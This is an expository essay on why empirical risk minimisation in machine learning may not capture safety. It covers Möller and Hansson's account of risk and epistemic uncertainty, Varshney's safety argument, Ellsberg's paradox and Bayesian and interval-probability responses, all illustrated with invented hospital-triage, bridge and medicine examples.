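# Risk and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning Safety, and the Limits of Risk Minimisation

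## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect past cases, pair each one with the right answer, and run a procedure that searches for a program whose answers come close to the recorded ones. The standard procedure chooses the candidate program with the lowest average error on the collected cases. Specialists call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and much of the field's theory starts from it.

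A program can have the lowest possible average error on its data and still be unsafe to use, because the average covers only the cases in that data. Suppose the data include nobody with a certain disease. A program that would send a patient with the disease home and one that would treat her can get the same score, so ERM doesn't favour the second, and an engineer can't tell from the score which one she has.

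A more contested claim is that safety has two parts: reducing risk (expected harm, calculated from known probabilities) and reducing epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge, including lack of knowledge of the probabilities). On this view, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) addresses only the first. Whether this is right depends on what "safety" means, what ERM guarantees and under which assumptions, and whether the proposed remedies do any better.

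### A short history of the claim

The two-part account of safety comes from the philosophy of engineering, particularly the work of Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson. Writers on safety had traditionally defined it as the inverse of risk, so a lower risk meant a safer system. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) objected that this definition leaves out deficiencies in knowledge, since any evaluation of risk in a real system is an estimate and may be poor. Möller, Hansson and Peterson published *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2006. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Möller drew on engineering practice to argue that reducing risk alone cannot fully account for several principles that safety engineers rely on. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 such principles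 into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research, brought the account to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He adopted its definition of safety and its four groups of principles, and concluded that ERM captures the risk component of safety but misses the uncertainty. One reason is that the training cases may come from a different population than the cases the system will later handle, and it may be impossible to find out which one. Even when they come from the right population, rare kinds of case may be missing. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Varshney said that for a person of a rare kind, "the machine learning algorithm just has to fill in things there without any information". He also pointed out that a system used on only a handful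 of cases may, by bad luck, do much worse on them than its long-run average.

Varshney didn't think this mattered in every application. He separated applications such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing from ones such as choosing the compression level of a video stream or the top story on a news site. In the second group, errors do little damage, there are billions of data points, and engineers can experiment freely, so he thought risk minimisation was enough.

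Later the same year he and Homa Alemzadeh, of the University of Virginia, extended the argument to surgical robots and self-driving cars. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, which they revised in 2017, discuss a fatal collision between a truck and a car on autopilot that failed to brake. It was the first known death in over 130 million miles of testing. The truck was unusually high, and white against a bright sky. A record of 130 million miles is a good average, and it was no help in a situation that the testing had hardly touched. (Anyone who traces the philosophical source through this paper should know that its text has "Moeller" and its bibliography "Möller".)

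Varshney wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had yet analysed machine learning with precise decision-theoretic definitions of safety. The two papers are best read as the first statement of the claim for machine learning, not as an account of the field today. Much of what they draw on was already old. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite work from 2000 on training data that do not match the data in use, and proposals to let a classifier decline to answer go back to 1970. The new step was to gather such problems under one definition of safety. Both papers argue for doing so from definitions and examples, and leave most of the mathematics to others.

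### An invented hospital and the basic vocabulary

An invented example makes the technical terms easier to follow. A hospital wants a tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. It trains the tool on the records of 10,000 past patients. The tool errs on 2% of ordinary patients. One in 10,000 patients at this hospital has a rare condition. Later, a referral centre, which takes difficult cases from other hospitals, starts to use the same tool. There, 5% of patients have the rare condition.

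Once training ends, the tool is a fixed rule. It takes what the nurse at the desk knows about a patient, such as age, pulse and main complaint, and returns "urgent" or "can wait". Textbooks call such a rule a predictor or a hypothesis and write it as h. People also loosely call it a model. The training sample is the 10,000 records, each of which pairs a description of a patient with the answer that turned out to be right. Deployment is the use of the tool on new patients, first at the hospital and then at the referral centre.

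Training also needs a number for how bad each mistake is, called the loss. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss equal to the error rate. Loss is different from harm, which Varshney, following Möller, defines as an unwanted outcome severe enough to count as a safety matter. A bad film recommendation doesn't qualify. A loss function usually depends only on the prediction and the right answer. In Varshney's example of a spam filter, a typical loss function gives the same loss whether the filter hides an urgent message from your boss or an unimportant one.

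A probability distribution is a list of everything that can happen, with a probability for each item. For a fair die, the list has six outcomes, each with probability 1/6. An expected value is the average over such a list, with each item weighted by its probability. Suppose a player must pay 12 dollars when a six comes up and nothing otherwise. Her expected loss is one sixth of 12 dollars, or 2 dollars per throw. She will pay about that much per throw on average over a long run, but on any single throw she will pay either 12 dollars or nothing.

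People who depend on a prediction often care about a single case, like the player with one throw. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a widely cited introduction to the subject, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her particular case. Developers usually report average reliability, which is a different quantity.

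For the hospital, the full distribution would list every combination of patient description and right answer, each with its probability. Anyone who had that list could compute the tool's expected loss exactly. Learning theory calls this expected loss the true risk, whether or not the loss measures any harm. Nobody has the list, so the hospital can only compute the average loss on its 10,000 records, called the empirical risk, and has to hope that it is close to the true risk.

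That hope rests on the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come independently from one fixed distribution. Independence means that once the distribution is known, one patient's case gives no further information about the next. This fails in an epidemic, for instance. The assumption of a fixed distribution matters more for the hospital. It means that the patients the tool is used on follow the same probabilities as the patients in the records.

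Hüllermeier and Waegeman use coin tosses to illustrate what goes wrong without it. A statistician can estimate a coin's bias from a long run of independent tosses and say how far off the estimate is likely to be. If somebody may swap the coin between tosses, neither the estimate nor the margin of error can be trusted. The triage example involves a similar change. The rare condition affects 1 patient in 10,000 under the training distribution, meaning the probabilities behind the hospital's records, but 5 in 100 under the deployment distribution at the referral centre. Any such difference is called distribution shift.

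### A fair coin and a coin that nobody has examined

The term "epistemic uncertainty" needs careful explanation because the whole claim depends on it. A laboratory has tossed one coin a hundred thousand times and found it fair. Nobody has examined a second coin, which may be bent or have two heads. The chance of heads on the next toss of the first coin is 1/2. Most people would also say 1/2 for the second, having no reason to favour either side. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the usual calculation agrees. If every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, is considered equally likely, the average chance of heads is also 1/2.

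So the same number describes two different situations, and new evidence shows the difference. If both coins land heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the first coin, as long as you trust the laboratory, but someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely for the coin from the drawer should now put its chance at 11/12.

The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from chance variation and remains even when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty about the drawer coin is also partly aleatoric, unless the coin has two heads or two tails. But it is epistemic too, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, in this case about the probability itself. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*,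 knowledge. Uncertainty can also be purely epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but chance plays no part, and a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

The difference matters to someone who has options besides deciding immediately, such as collecting more data first or refusing to decide. A triage tool that could pass a puzzling patient to a doctor would have such an option. The difference may not matter to someone who must bet on a single toss right now, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way.

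Real decisions rarely come with known probabilities, as the first coin does. Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice, coins and roulette wheels that everyone supposes to be fair. He holds that engineers who treat a practical problem as one of known probabilities have chosen to simplify it. Even a well-measured failure rate may not apply in a new setting, such as the referral centre.

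The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coins suggest. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands better than chance, so what looked like pure randomness would turn out to be missing information. The same can happen in triage. Suppose two patients have the same age, pulse and complaint, but only one is in danger. Given only those three facts, the difference between them is chance. A blood test that separates them removes the chance element, but the hospital then needs more records to learn how to read the test. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two notions depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, outcomes and candidate predictors the analyst has chosen to consider. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how physicists and machine learning researchers use the terms, warns that they can be ambiguous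 and that not everyone uses them consistently.

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that goes away with more data, but this definition is inconsistent in a way that bears directly on safety. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it cannot be right as it stands, using an example that can be restated with coins. Somebody secretly sets a switch to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. In room A, every observation is a fresh coin toss unrelated to the switch. In room B, every observation shows the switch's setting. All the training data come from room A, and the task is to predict an observation in room B. A million more records from room A leave the probability of a 1 at exactly one half, while a single observation in room B gives the answer. The uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, since anyone who knew the setting would have none, yet more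 data from room A cannot reduce it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more data from the same source and a part that shrinks only with data from a different source.

The triage tool's situation differs slightly from room A, because the hospital occasionally sees a patient with the rare condition, so more records from the same wards would eventually help. Young also works out this intermediate case and finds that the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the share that come from room B. If that share is small enough, a sample of any realistic size leaves the observer almost as ignorant as before.

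## Risk as expected harm, and epistemic uncertainty as a second component of safety

"Risk", the other term in the two-part account of safety, has at least five established meanings. Möller lists them, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, illustrates each with smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Lung cancer is one of the major risks for smokers.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
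3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life may be as high as 50%.
4. The fact that somebody decides under known probabilities. Researchers know the probabilities of smoking-related diseases so well that choosing whether to smoke counts as a "decision under risk".
5. The expectation value of unwanted events, which is the severity of each event weighted by its probability. The total risk from smoking is higher than the risk from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.

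(Hansson puts the last two in the opposite order, so "risk in sense 4" means different things in different papers.)

Expectation values go back to the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is recent. According to Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usage entered risk analysis with an influential 1975 American study of reactor safety. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts think it is the only correct one.

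Varshney combines two items on the list by defining risk as the expected value of the cost of harm when the outcome is unknown but its probability distribution is known. Multiplying a guessed probability by a severity gives an expected value, but not a risk in Varshney's sense, because the distribution isn't known.

This makes his claim that risk minimisation "captures the risk component of safety" a little awkward. In learning theory, true risk is risk in the sense of an expectation value, but it isn't risk in the sense of known probabilities unless the engineers treat their training sample as a good enough substitute for the unknown distribution.

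### When an outcome counts as a harm

To calculate expected harm, an analyst needs a list of harms and a number for each. Only outcomes above the severity threshold belong on the list, and Möller defends the threshold by appeal to ordinary usage. A blank lottery ticket is unwelcome, but people would not call it a safety problem unless the lottery were something like Russian roulette. In the triage example, if the tool labels a patient with a sprained wrist "urgent", a doctor loses a few minutes, but if it tells a patient in danger to wait, the patient may die. Only the death is a harm, yet a loss of 1 per wrong answer gives both mistakes the same weight.

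Write p for the probability of an outcome, c for its cost and τ for the threshold. Then

expected harm = Σ p · c, summed over the outcomes with c > τ.

Varshney gives no value for the threshold τ, but says that society can measure the costs, "sometimes with difficulty". Varshney and Alemzadeh also leave out consequences that are delayed and only hypothetical, such as the worse life someone may have after an algorithm shows her an advertisement for a lower-paying job. This exclusion is debatable, because small losses of income across a million people add up to a large loss, which a threshold applied to each outcome separately excludes.

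The numbers also have to contain more than a ranking. Most people would rank a death above a broken leg and a broken leg above a bruise. Möller asks how many broken legs there are to a death, and has no clear answer, yet the expectation depends on it. Suppose one treatment carries a 1% chance of death and another a 30% chance of a broken leg, and give a broken leg a severity of 1. If a death has a severity of 10, the expected harms are 0.1 and 0.3, so the treatment that may kill has the lower risk. If a death has a severity of 1,000, they are 10 and 0.3, and the order is reversed. Both scales rank the harms in the same way. The analyst therefore needs an interval scale, which fixes how large the gaps between harms are relative to one another, as the Celsius scale does for temperatures. (To say that one option is *twice* as risky as another, she also needs a true zero, and "no harm" is the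 natural candidate.)

In practice, analysts often count only deaths and assume that lesser harms go up and down with them. Möller thinks this is sometimes reasonable and sometimes far-fetched. Even deaths may not all be equally severe. People disagree sharply about whether it is as bad for a medical procedure to kill a patient of 95 as one of 25.

### The case for expected value, and two medicines

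An analyst who has all these numbers could still summarise them in other ways, such as by looking only at the worst case. The usual argument for using the expectation is that always choosing the option with the lowest expected harm leads to the least total harm in the long run. This relies on the law of large numbers, under which the average result of repeated independent trials with the same probabilities converges to the expected value as the number of trials grows.

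Möller illustrates the argument with heart disease. If the expected number of deaths from heart attacks in a country is 400,000 a year, then about 400,000 people will die. A new treatment that lowers the expected number by 100,000 will save about 100,000 of them. It is hard to see an objection to using expected value when the numbers are this large.

As a counterexample without large numbers, he imagines a future in which only about 20 people a year die of heart attacks and society has to choose between two medicines.

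| | What may happen | Expected deaths | Most deaths possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine A | 1,000,000 die with probability 0.00001, otherwise nobody | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Medicine B | 30 die with probability 0.5, otherwise nobody | 15 | 30 |

A has the lower risk by expected value. Someone who objects to this measure may say that B is safer because it can never kill more than 30 people, and Möller thinks they need not be irrational.

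The choice between A and B is closer than it may look. With A, there is a 99.999% chance that nobody dies, while B kills 30 people half the time. If society used the same medicine every year for a thousand years, B would kill about 15,000 people, while A would have a 99% chance of killing none. A's lower average of 10 deaths a year would only emerge over hundreds of thousands of years, so the long-run argument doesn't settle the matter in A's favour. Choosing A for one year is a bet, and it may well be a good one, but the law of large numbers doesn't show that everyone has to take it.

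The medicines example doesn't support a second component of safety, though, because both probabilities are known exactly and there is no epistemic uncertainty. Someone who prefers B is objecting to one way of summarising known probabilities, and could answer that objection by giving extra weight to very large disasters. Varshney's point about systems that see only a handful of cases doesn't involve epistemic uncertainty either. The uncertainty he describes is aleatoric, because the hospital would still face it if it knew every probability exactly.

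### A bridge in the jungle

Möller argues for the second component with two versions of a story that differ in how much people know. In the first, you are walking alone in the jungle and come to an old wooden bridge that looks unsafe. People in the local village have told you that the probability of a breakdown is less than 1 in 10,000 for this type of bridge. In the second, you are with a team of scientists, who investigate the bridge carefully and conclude that the probability is 1 in 5,000.

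The stated probability is now at least twice as high, and a fall would be just as bad. Möller nevertheless thinks it "not unreasonable" to prefer the second situation in terms of safety, because it involves much less epistemic uncertainty. If he is right, safety depends on epistemic uncertainty as well as expected harm.

Most people would probably share the preference, but expected harm alone can explain it. The villagers were talking about a type of bridge and the scientists about this bridge, which looks unsafe. A sensible traveller wouldn't adopt the villagers' figure as her own. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the villagers are badly wrong and that, if they are, the bridge gives way under 1 traveller in 10. Her probability of a fall is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is about 0.0011, or 1 in 900. That is more than five times the scientists' figure, so she should prefer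 the inspected bridge.

A better test would keep her considered probability the same in both cases, and an example from Möller comes closer to doing this. Two methods of producing energy have the same probability of severe failure, according to the best available estimates. One is old and well tested. The other is new, and although engineers have tested it as far as they can, they don't have the same record of how the whole system performs. Möller thinks it may be reasonable to call the new method riskier. I suspect many readers will find this example less convincing than the one about the bridges.

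If the estimate for the new method already allows for the surprises that new technology brings, it isn't obvious what the uncertainty should add. Some decision theorists hold that it adds nothing, because probabilities can express all uncertainty. Varshney mentions this view and sets it aside.

Möller applies a strict test to other proposed components of safety. He denies, for example, that control is part of the concept, although many people feel safer when they have it. A nuclear plant that depends on frequent human decisions may be less safe than an automatic one, because people make mistakes and react slowly. Where control does affect safety, it does so by changing the probability of an accident. A critic can ask whether epistemic uncertainty also matters only through that probability, and the bridge example doesn't answer this.

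An inspection doesn't make a bridge stronger, so the scientists can have made it safer only if safety depends on more than the planks and ropes. Möller accepts that his account requires this. *Analysing Safety* concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, since every evaluation of risk in a real system is an estimate. Möller instead proposes an intersubjective concept, in which safety depends roughly on what people can jointly know. In that sense the inspected bridge can be safer, because the people about to cross it have better grounds for their estimate.

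### Spare strength and lifeboats

In *Safe Design*, Hansson draws on what engineers do, starting with safety factors, so the argument doesn't depend on intuitions about bridges in the jungle. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to carry twice the largest load it will meet in practice. Food toxicologists have traditionally used a factor of 100, allowing people one hundredth of the highest dose that had no observable effect on animals.

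Standard accounts of structural mechanics give five reasons for the extra strength:

- loads may be higher than the engineers foresaw
- the material may be worse than they foresaw
- their theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect
- it may fail in a way that nobody knows about
- somebody may make a mistake, for instance in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but they may have too little data to choose the right probability curve. Two standard curves can fit the same test results equally well and still differ greatly at the extremes, where structures break. Hansson quotes an engineer, T. L. Zhu, who saw safety factors as a stopgap. Zhu wrote in 1993 that calculated reliability was in theory a much more reasonable basis for design than safety factors, but that safety factors would still dominate "for a period" because statistical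 data were lacking.

That may be right about loads and materials. The other three reasons concern errors in the theory or in how people apply it, and Hansson finds it difficult to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such an error. A factory hall has three safety valves, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 1 in a billion chance that all of them fail. But a single fire could destroy all three, and so could one mistake in maintenance. Even if the figure for each valve is accurate, the answer may be far too low, because the multiplication assumes that the valves fail independently.

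Hansson's other main example begins with the Titanic, whose hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could fill with water without danger. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. When it sank in 1912, 1,500 people died. Hansson then imagines that a shipbuilder has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that the probability of sinking is extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and the same money could save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and an error could lead to disaster.

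Real projects follow similar reasoning. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson writes that the usual standards of risk analysis would not require all these barriers. They make sense as protection in case a canister fails for a reason the calculations leave out.

Someone who believes in expected harm can agree with Hansson about the lifeboats but reject his explanation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out that safety assessments have sometimes been badly wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, and argue that risk assessment should account for this possibility more explicitly and quantitatively. Suppose the analysis of Hansson's ship gives a 1 in a billion chance of sinking on a voyage, but 1 in 10,000 such analyses contains a serious mistake, and ships with mistaken analyses sink once in 100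 voyages. The possibility of a mistake then adds a 1 in a million chance of sinking, a thousand times the calculated figure. The cost per life saved drops from 1,000 million dollars to about 1 million, so expected harm may now justify the lifeboats.

This result depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is hard to establish. If only 1 analysis in 10 million were seriously mistaken, the same calculation would give about 500 million dollars per life saved, and the lifeboats would again look like a waste of money. A familiar type of ship may have a record of past analyses to consult, but a new design has none, so the decision would depend on a guess. Hansson's argument is strongest here, because even if a probability could in principle represent the chance of such an error, nobody has a good way to determine it.

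His argument also doesn't give engineers a way to decide how much protection against unknown errors is enough. The calculations for the lifeboats may be wrong too, so the same reasoning would support adding a second set of lifeboats.

### The resulting definition

Reducing risk is obviously desirable, but Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal that concerns knowledge and not a practical goal. He gives two reasons why it still serves safety. First, people who know more can make better decisions, so a traveller whose scientists find rotten planks can turn back. Second, someone who chooses the better understood of two options keeps the risk within stricter bounds. Suppose an old process fails between 1 and 3 times in 10,000 runs, and a new one is known only to fail between 0 and 50 times. The new process may be better, but it may also be far worse.

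Both reasons treat reducing uncertainty as a way to lower risk, or at least to put a limit on it. *Safety and decision-making* makes the stronger claim that reducing uncertainty is part of safety itself. The weaker claim is probably enough for machine learning, since a training method that ignores what the hospital doesn't know about its future patients falls short on either view.

The definition that Varshney took over fits in one line: "Safety is the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events." He follows a handbook chapter that Möller published in 2012, which builds on the 2006 paper with Hansson and Peterson. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that safety involves reducing both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. ("Expected" has its everyday meaning here, of harms that somebody foresaw.)

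The definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two components against each other. The inspected bridge may be preferable at 1 in 5,000 and surely isn't at 1 in 5, but the definition doesn't set the point at which the preference should change. Finding that point would require a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and specialists don't agree on one. Some proposals divide probability values into possible and impossible ones, which usually gives an interval, such as a 5% to 20% chance of an epidemic in the next ten years. Others assign each probability value a number for how plausible or reliable it is. Möller suspects that a general measure of what we do not know may be unattainable.

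Without such a measure, the definition can rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other in both respects. It therefore can't rank the two bridges in its own motivating example, because one has the lower stated probability and the other has the lower uncertainty.

Safety may also have more than two components. Möller discusses the steel cables that keep cars from leaving the road. They prevent many deadly car accidents but are very dangerous for motorcyclists. Because there are many more cars than motorcycles, the cables lower the expected harm overall, but one can still doubt whether they make the road safer if motorcyclists bear much more of the risk. He admits that this suggestion is controversial. Similarly, a triage tool with a good average record could leave most of the harm to the few patients with the rare condition.

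Möller's 2012 chapter also qualifies the claim that safety is more than the antonym of risk. The claim holds if "risk" means expected harm, but he finds it more plausible that the two are opposites if "risk" also covers epistemic uncertainty. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "risk" means, and someone who uses the word in the broad sense could agree with him about which bridges and ships are safe.

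In machine learning, however, "risk" has a fixed and narrow meaning that people outside the field are unlikely to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports linguistic evidence that technical definitions of risk have had virtually no effect on how people use the word elsewhere. A hospital manager who hears that the engineers have minimised the triage tool's risk could easily think that this includes the risk to patients the engineers know least about.

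## Whether epistemic uncertainty can be reduced to probability

Varshney set aside the view that probabilities can express all uncertainty. If that view is right, safety has only one component. An engineer could turn every gap in her knowledge into a probability, and the expected harm would already account for what she doesn't know.

### A probability for everything

The view belongs to the Bayesian school, named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem is the rule for revising a probability in response to new evidence. Its main 20th-century founders, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, held that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and that a person can assign one without a record of past cases.

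Ramsey and de Finetti measured the strength of a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain, and will pay $0.60 for a ticket on either outcome that pays $1 if it happens. Someone can sell her both tickets for $1.20, and she will get $1 back whatever the weather. If her beliefs obeyed the laws of probability, nobody could use such bets to guarantee her a loss.

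Savage started from preferences instead. In 1954 he proved that a person whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if she assigned one definite probability to every event and a numerical value to every outcome, then chose the option with the highest expected value. One axiom requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (first published in 1982), Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988) point out that a strict Bayesian must decide two cases the same way if they involve the same probabilities and the same values. She therefore has no reason to prefer the older of Möller's two energy plants if, all things considered, she thinks a severe failure is equally probable and equally bad at both.

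Bayesians accept that lack of knowledge matters when there is a chance to learn something, but deny that it should count against an option for its own sake. Suppose you can bet 10 dollars at even odds on either side of the laboratory's fair coin or of the coin nobody has examined. With no further information, both bets are worth nothing on average. Watching one trial toss first doesn't help with the fair coin. But if you began by thinking every bias of the unexamined coin equally likely, the side that came up has a 2/3 chance of coming up again, so betting on that side is worth 3.33 dollars on average. A Bayesian would therefore pay up to that much to see the trial toss.

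### Ellsberg's urn

The opposing tradition goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. One of his examples is a champagne maker who knows that a nearly constant share of the bottles will burst, so she can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of production. Someone deciding whether to start a new kind of business has no comparable record of past cases.

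A Bayesian can accept all this and reply that the entrepreneur still has a degree of belief, however poorly founded, and acts on it. But Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, found a case where many people don't act on any single set of probabilities. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

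| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they were choosing the bet with the higher probability of winning, the first preference would mean that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

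P(yellow) appears on both sides of the second line, so it cancels and leaves P(black) > P(red). This contradicts the first line, so no probabilities fit both choices. Attitudes to money can't explain the choices, since every bet pays 100 dollars or nothing.

Each time, though, people take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Bet 1 has a chance of exactly 1/3, while bet 2's could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Bet 4 has a chance of exactly 2/3, while bet 3's could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) held that many reasonable people neither tend nor wish to obey Savage's axioms in such situations, but that their behaviour is still "deliberate and orderly".

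### Whether the common choices are mistakes

The standard Bayesian reply is that these people have made an error and should correct it when someone points it out. If the ball is yellow, bets 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do bets 3 and 4, so yellow shouldn't affect either choice. In the table's other columns, bet 1 is identical to bet 3, and bet 2 to bet 4. Anyone who takes bet 1 over bet 2 should therefore take bet 3 over bet 4.

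Defenders of the common choices answer that the columns can't be evaluated separately. In bet 4, fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so the unknown proportion doesn't affect the chance of winning, a fact that is hidden when the yellow column is covered.

Bayesians can also try to show that the preference costs money. Suppose a woman judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. She holds bet 3 and pays 1 dollar to exchange it for bet 4. Then someone draws the ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay 100 dollars. If it isn't, bet 3 now pays on red and bet 4 on black. The chance of red is at least 1/3, and the chance of black may be zero, so she pays another dollar to get bet 3 back. She ends up with what bet 3 would have paid her, minus 1 dollar if the ball is yellow and 2 dollars if it isn't.

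She can avoid this by anticipating it and keeping to her original plan, but then she must refuse an exchange that looks attractive when offered. This is a drawback of preferring known chances, though it doesn't obviously make the preference irrational, since people often have good reasons to keep to a plan.

Another reply is that a person can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mixture in the urn, her chance of winning is then half of 60/90, or 1/3, the same as for red. So a person who may choose her colour can turn the unknown chance into a known one. This works well for urns but less well for safety, because a traveller facing one unexamined bridge can't choose whether to bet on its planks being sound or rotten.

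It is also unclear how common the preference is. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with 10 red balls and 20 black or white ones to find the point at which people became indifferent between the known and the unknown chance. They report ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for preferring known chances, "only as a secondary phenomenon". This weakens Ellsberg's account as a description of most people, but doesn't affect his claim that a reasonable person may prefer known chances.

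Hansson makes a different objection, that no human being could live as the Bayesian ideal requires. A Bayesian is never certain of a fact and can only give it a high probability. Real people take most things for granted, because they couldn't think if they doubted everything, and they reopen a question when the stakes go up. Someone who has checked a revolver says he knows it is empty, but if you point it at his head and ask whether you may pull the trigger, he will say no. Hansson thinks this behaviour is sensible given the limits of the human mind, and that we lack a theory of it.

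He is surely right about everyday life. But a hospital that wants to know whether its triage tool is safe needs probabilities only for the few questions that matter most, not for every proposition, and people can assign that many.

### Intervals, sets and weights

Those who reject a single probability can replace it with an interval, such as "between 0 and 2/3" for the chance of drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn. A more general replacement is a set of probability distributions. For the urn, this set has 61 members, one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60. The set preserves information that separate intervals for black and yellow would lose. The chance of each colour ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, but every member gives "black or yellow" a chance of exactly 2/3.

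Using an interval also lets a bettor avoid a guaranteed loss. A woman who puts the chance of black between 0 and 2/3 can refuse to pay anything for a 1-dollar ticket on black, and also refuse to sell one for less than 67 cents. Ramsey and de Finetti's argument needs the further assumption that she would buy and sell the ticket at the same price, which is close to what they set out to prove.

Engineers can mix the two approaches. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) describe probability-bound analysis, which uses intervals for the components whose chance behaviour is poorly known and ordinary probabilities for the rest. Suppose that an alarm fails if its power supply or its sensor fails, and that these two fail independently. The power supply fails 1 time in 1,000, and the new sensor fails between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 time in 100. The alarm then fails between about 1.1 and 11 times in 1,000.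 A single guess for the sensor's failure rate would have hidden this tenfold range.

An analyst who has only intervals may need a further rule to choose between options. If one alarm fails between 1 and 11 times in 1,000 and another between 4 and 6, the intervals don't show which to buy. A common rule is to compare the worst values, but this can be very cautious because one far-fetched member of the set may determine the choice.

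Gärdenfors and Sahlin address this by giving each probability a weight. In their example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match very well and thinks they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. She has heard that one player in the third is excellent and the other a poor amateur, but not which is which. If she has to give a probability that a particular player will win, she will say 1/2 for all three matches, even though her knowledge differs greatly between them.

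A second-order probability, meaning a probability about probabilities, can describe the difference. For the first match, nearly all the weight is close to 1/2. For the second it is spread out, and for the third it sits near 0 and near 1. But when Miss Julie makes a single bet, the laws of probability require her to average, and each average is 1/2, so these differences in what she knows don't affect her bet.

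Gärdenfors and Sahlin's weights, which they call epistemic reliability, aren't probabilities, so she doesn't use them to average the probabilities. She discards every probability whose reliability falls below a threshold, finds each option's lowest expected value under the remaining probabilities, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose the bet pays 30 dollars if the given player wins and loses 20 otherwise, so that at a probability of 1/2 it is worth 5 dollars on average. Suppose also, for illustration, that the probabilities she keeps run from 0.48 to 0.52 for the first match, from 0.2 to 0.8 for the second and from 0.05 to 0.95 for the third. The bet's lowest expected values are a gain of 4 dollars, a loss of 10 and a loss of 17.50, so she bets on the first match and declines the others.

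The threshold reflects how willing she is to risk discarding the correct probability. She becomes an ordinary Bayesian if she sets it so high that only one probability remains, while at zero she considers every probability and plans for the worst case. The theory doesn't specify the right level, and a critic can also ask how far the reliability judgements themselves can be trusted.

Some people treat cases like these as grounds for abandoning Bayesianism. Hosni (2016), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, compares the dispute to an older one between classical logic and its rivals, and looks for a theory that is still Bayesian. The comparison is helpful because Bayesianism can be revised as well as kept unchanged or abandoned.

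### A calculation of doubt

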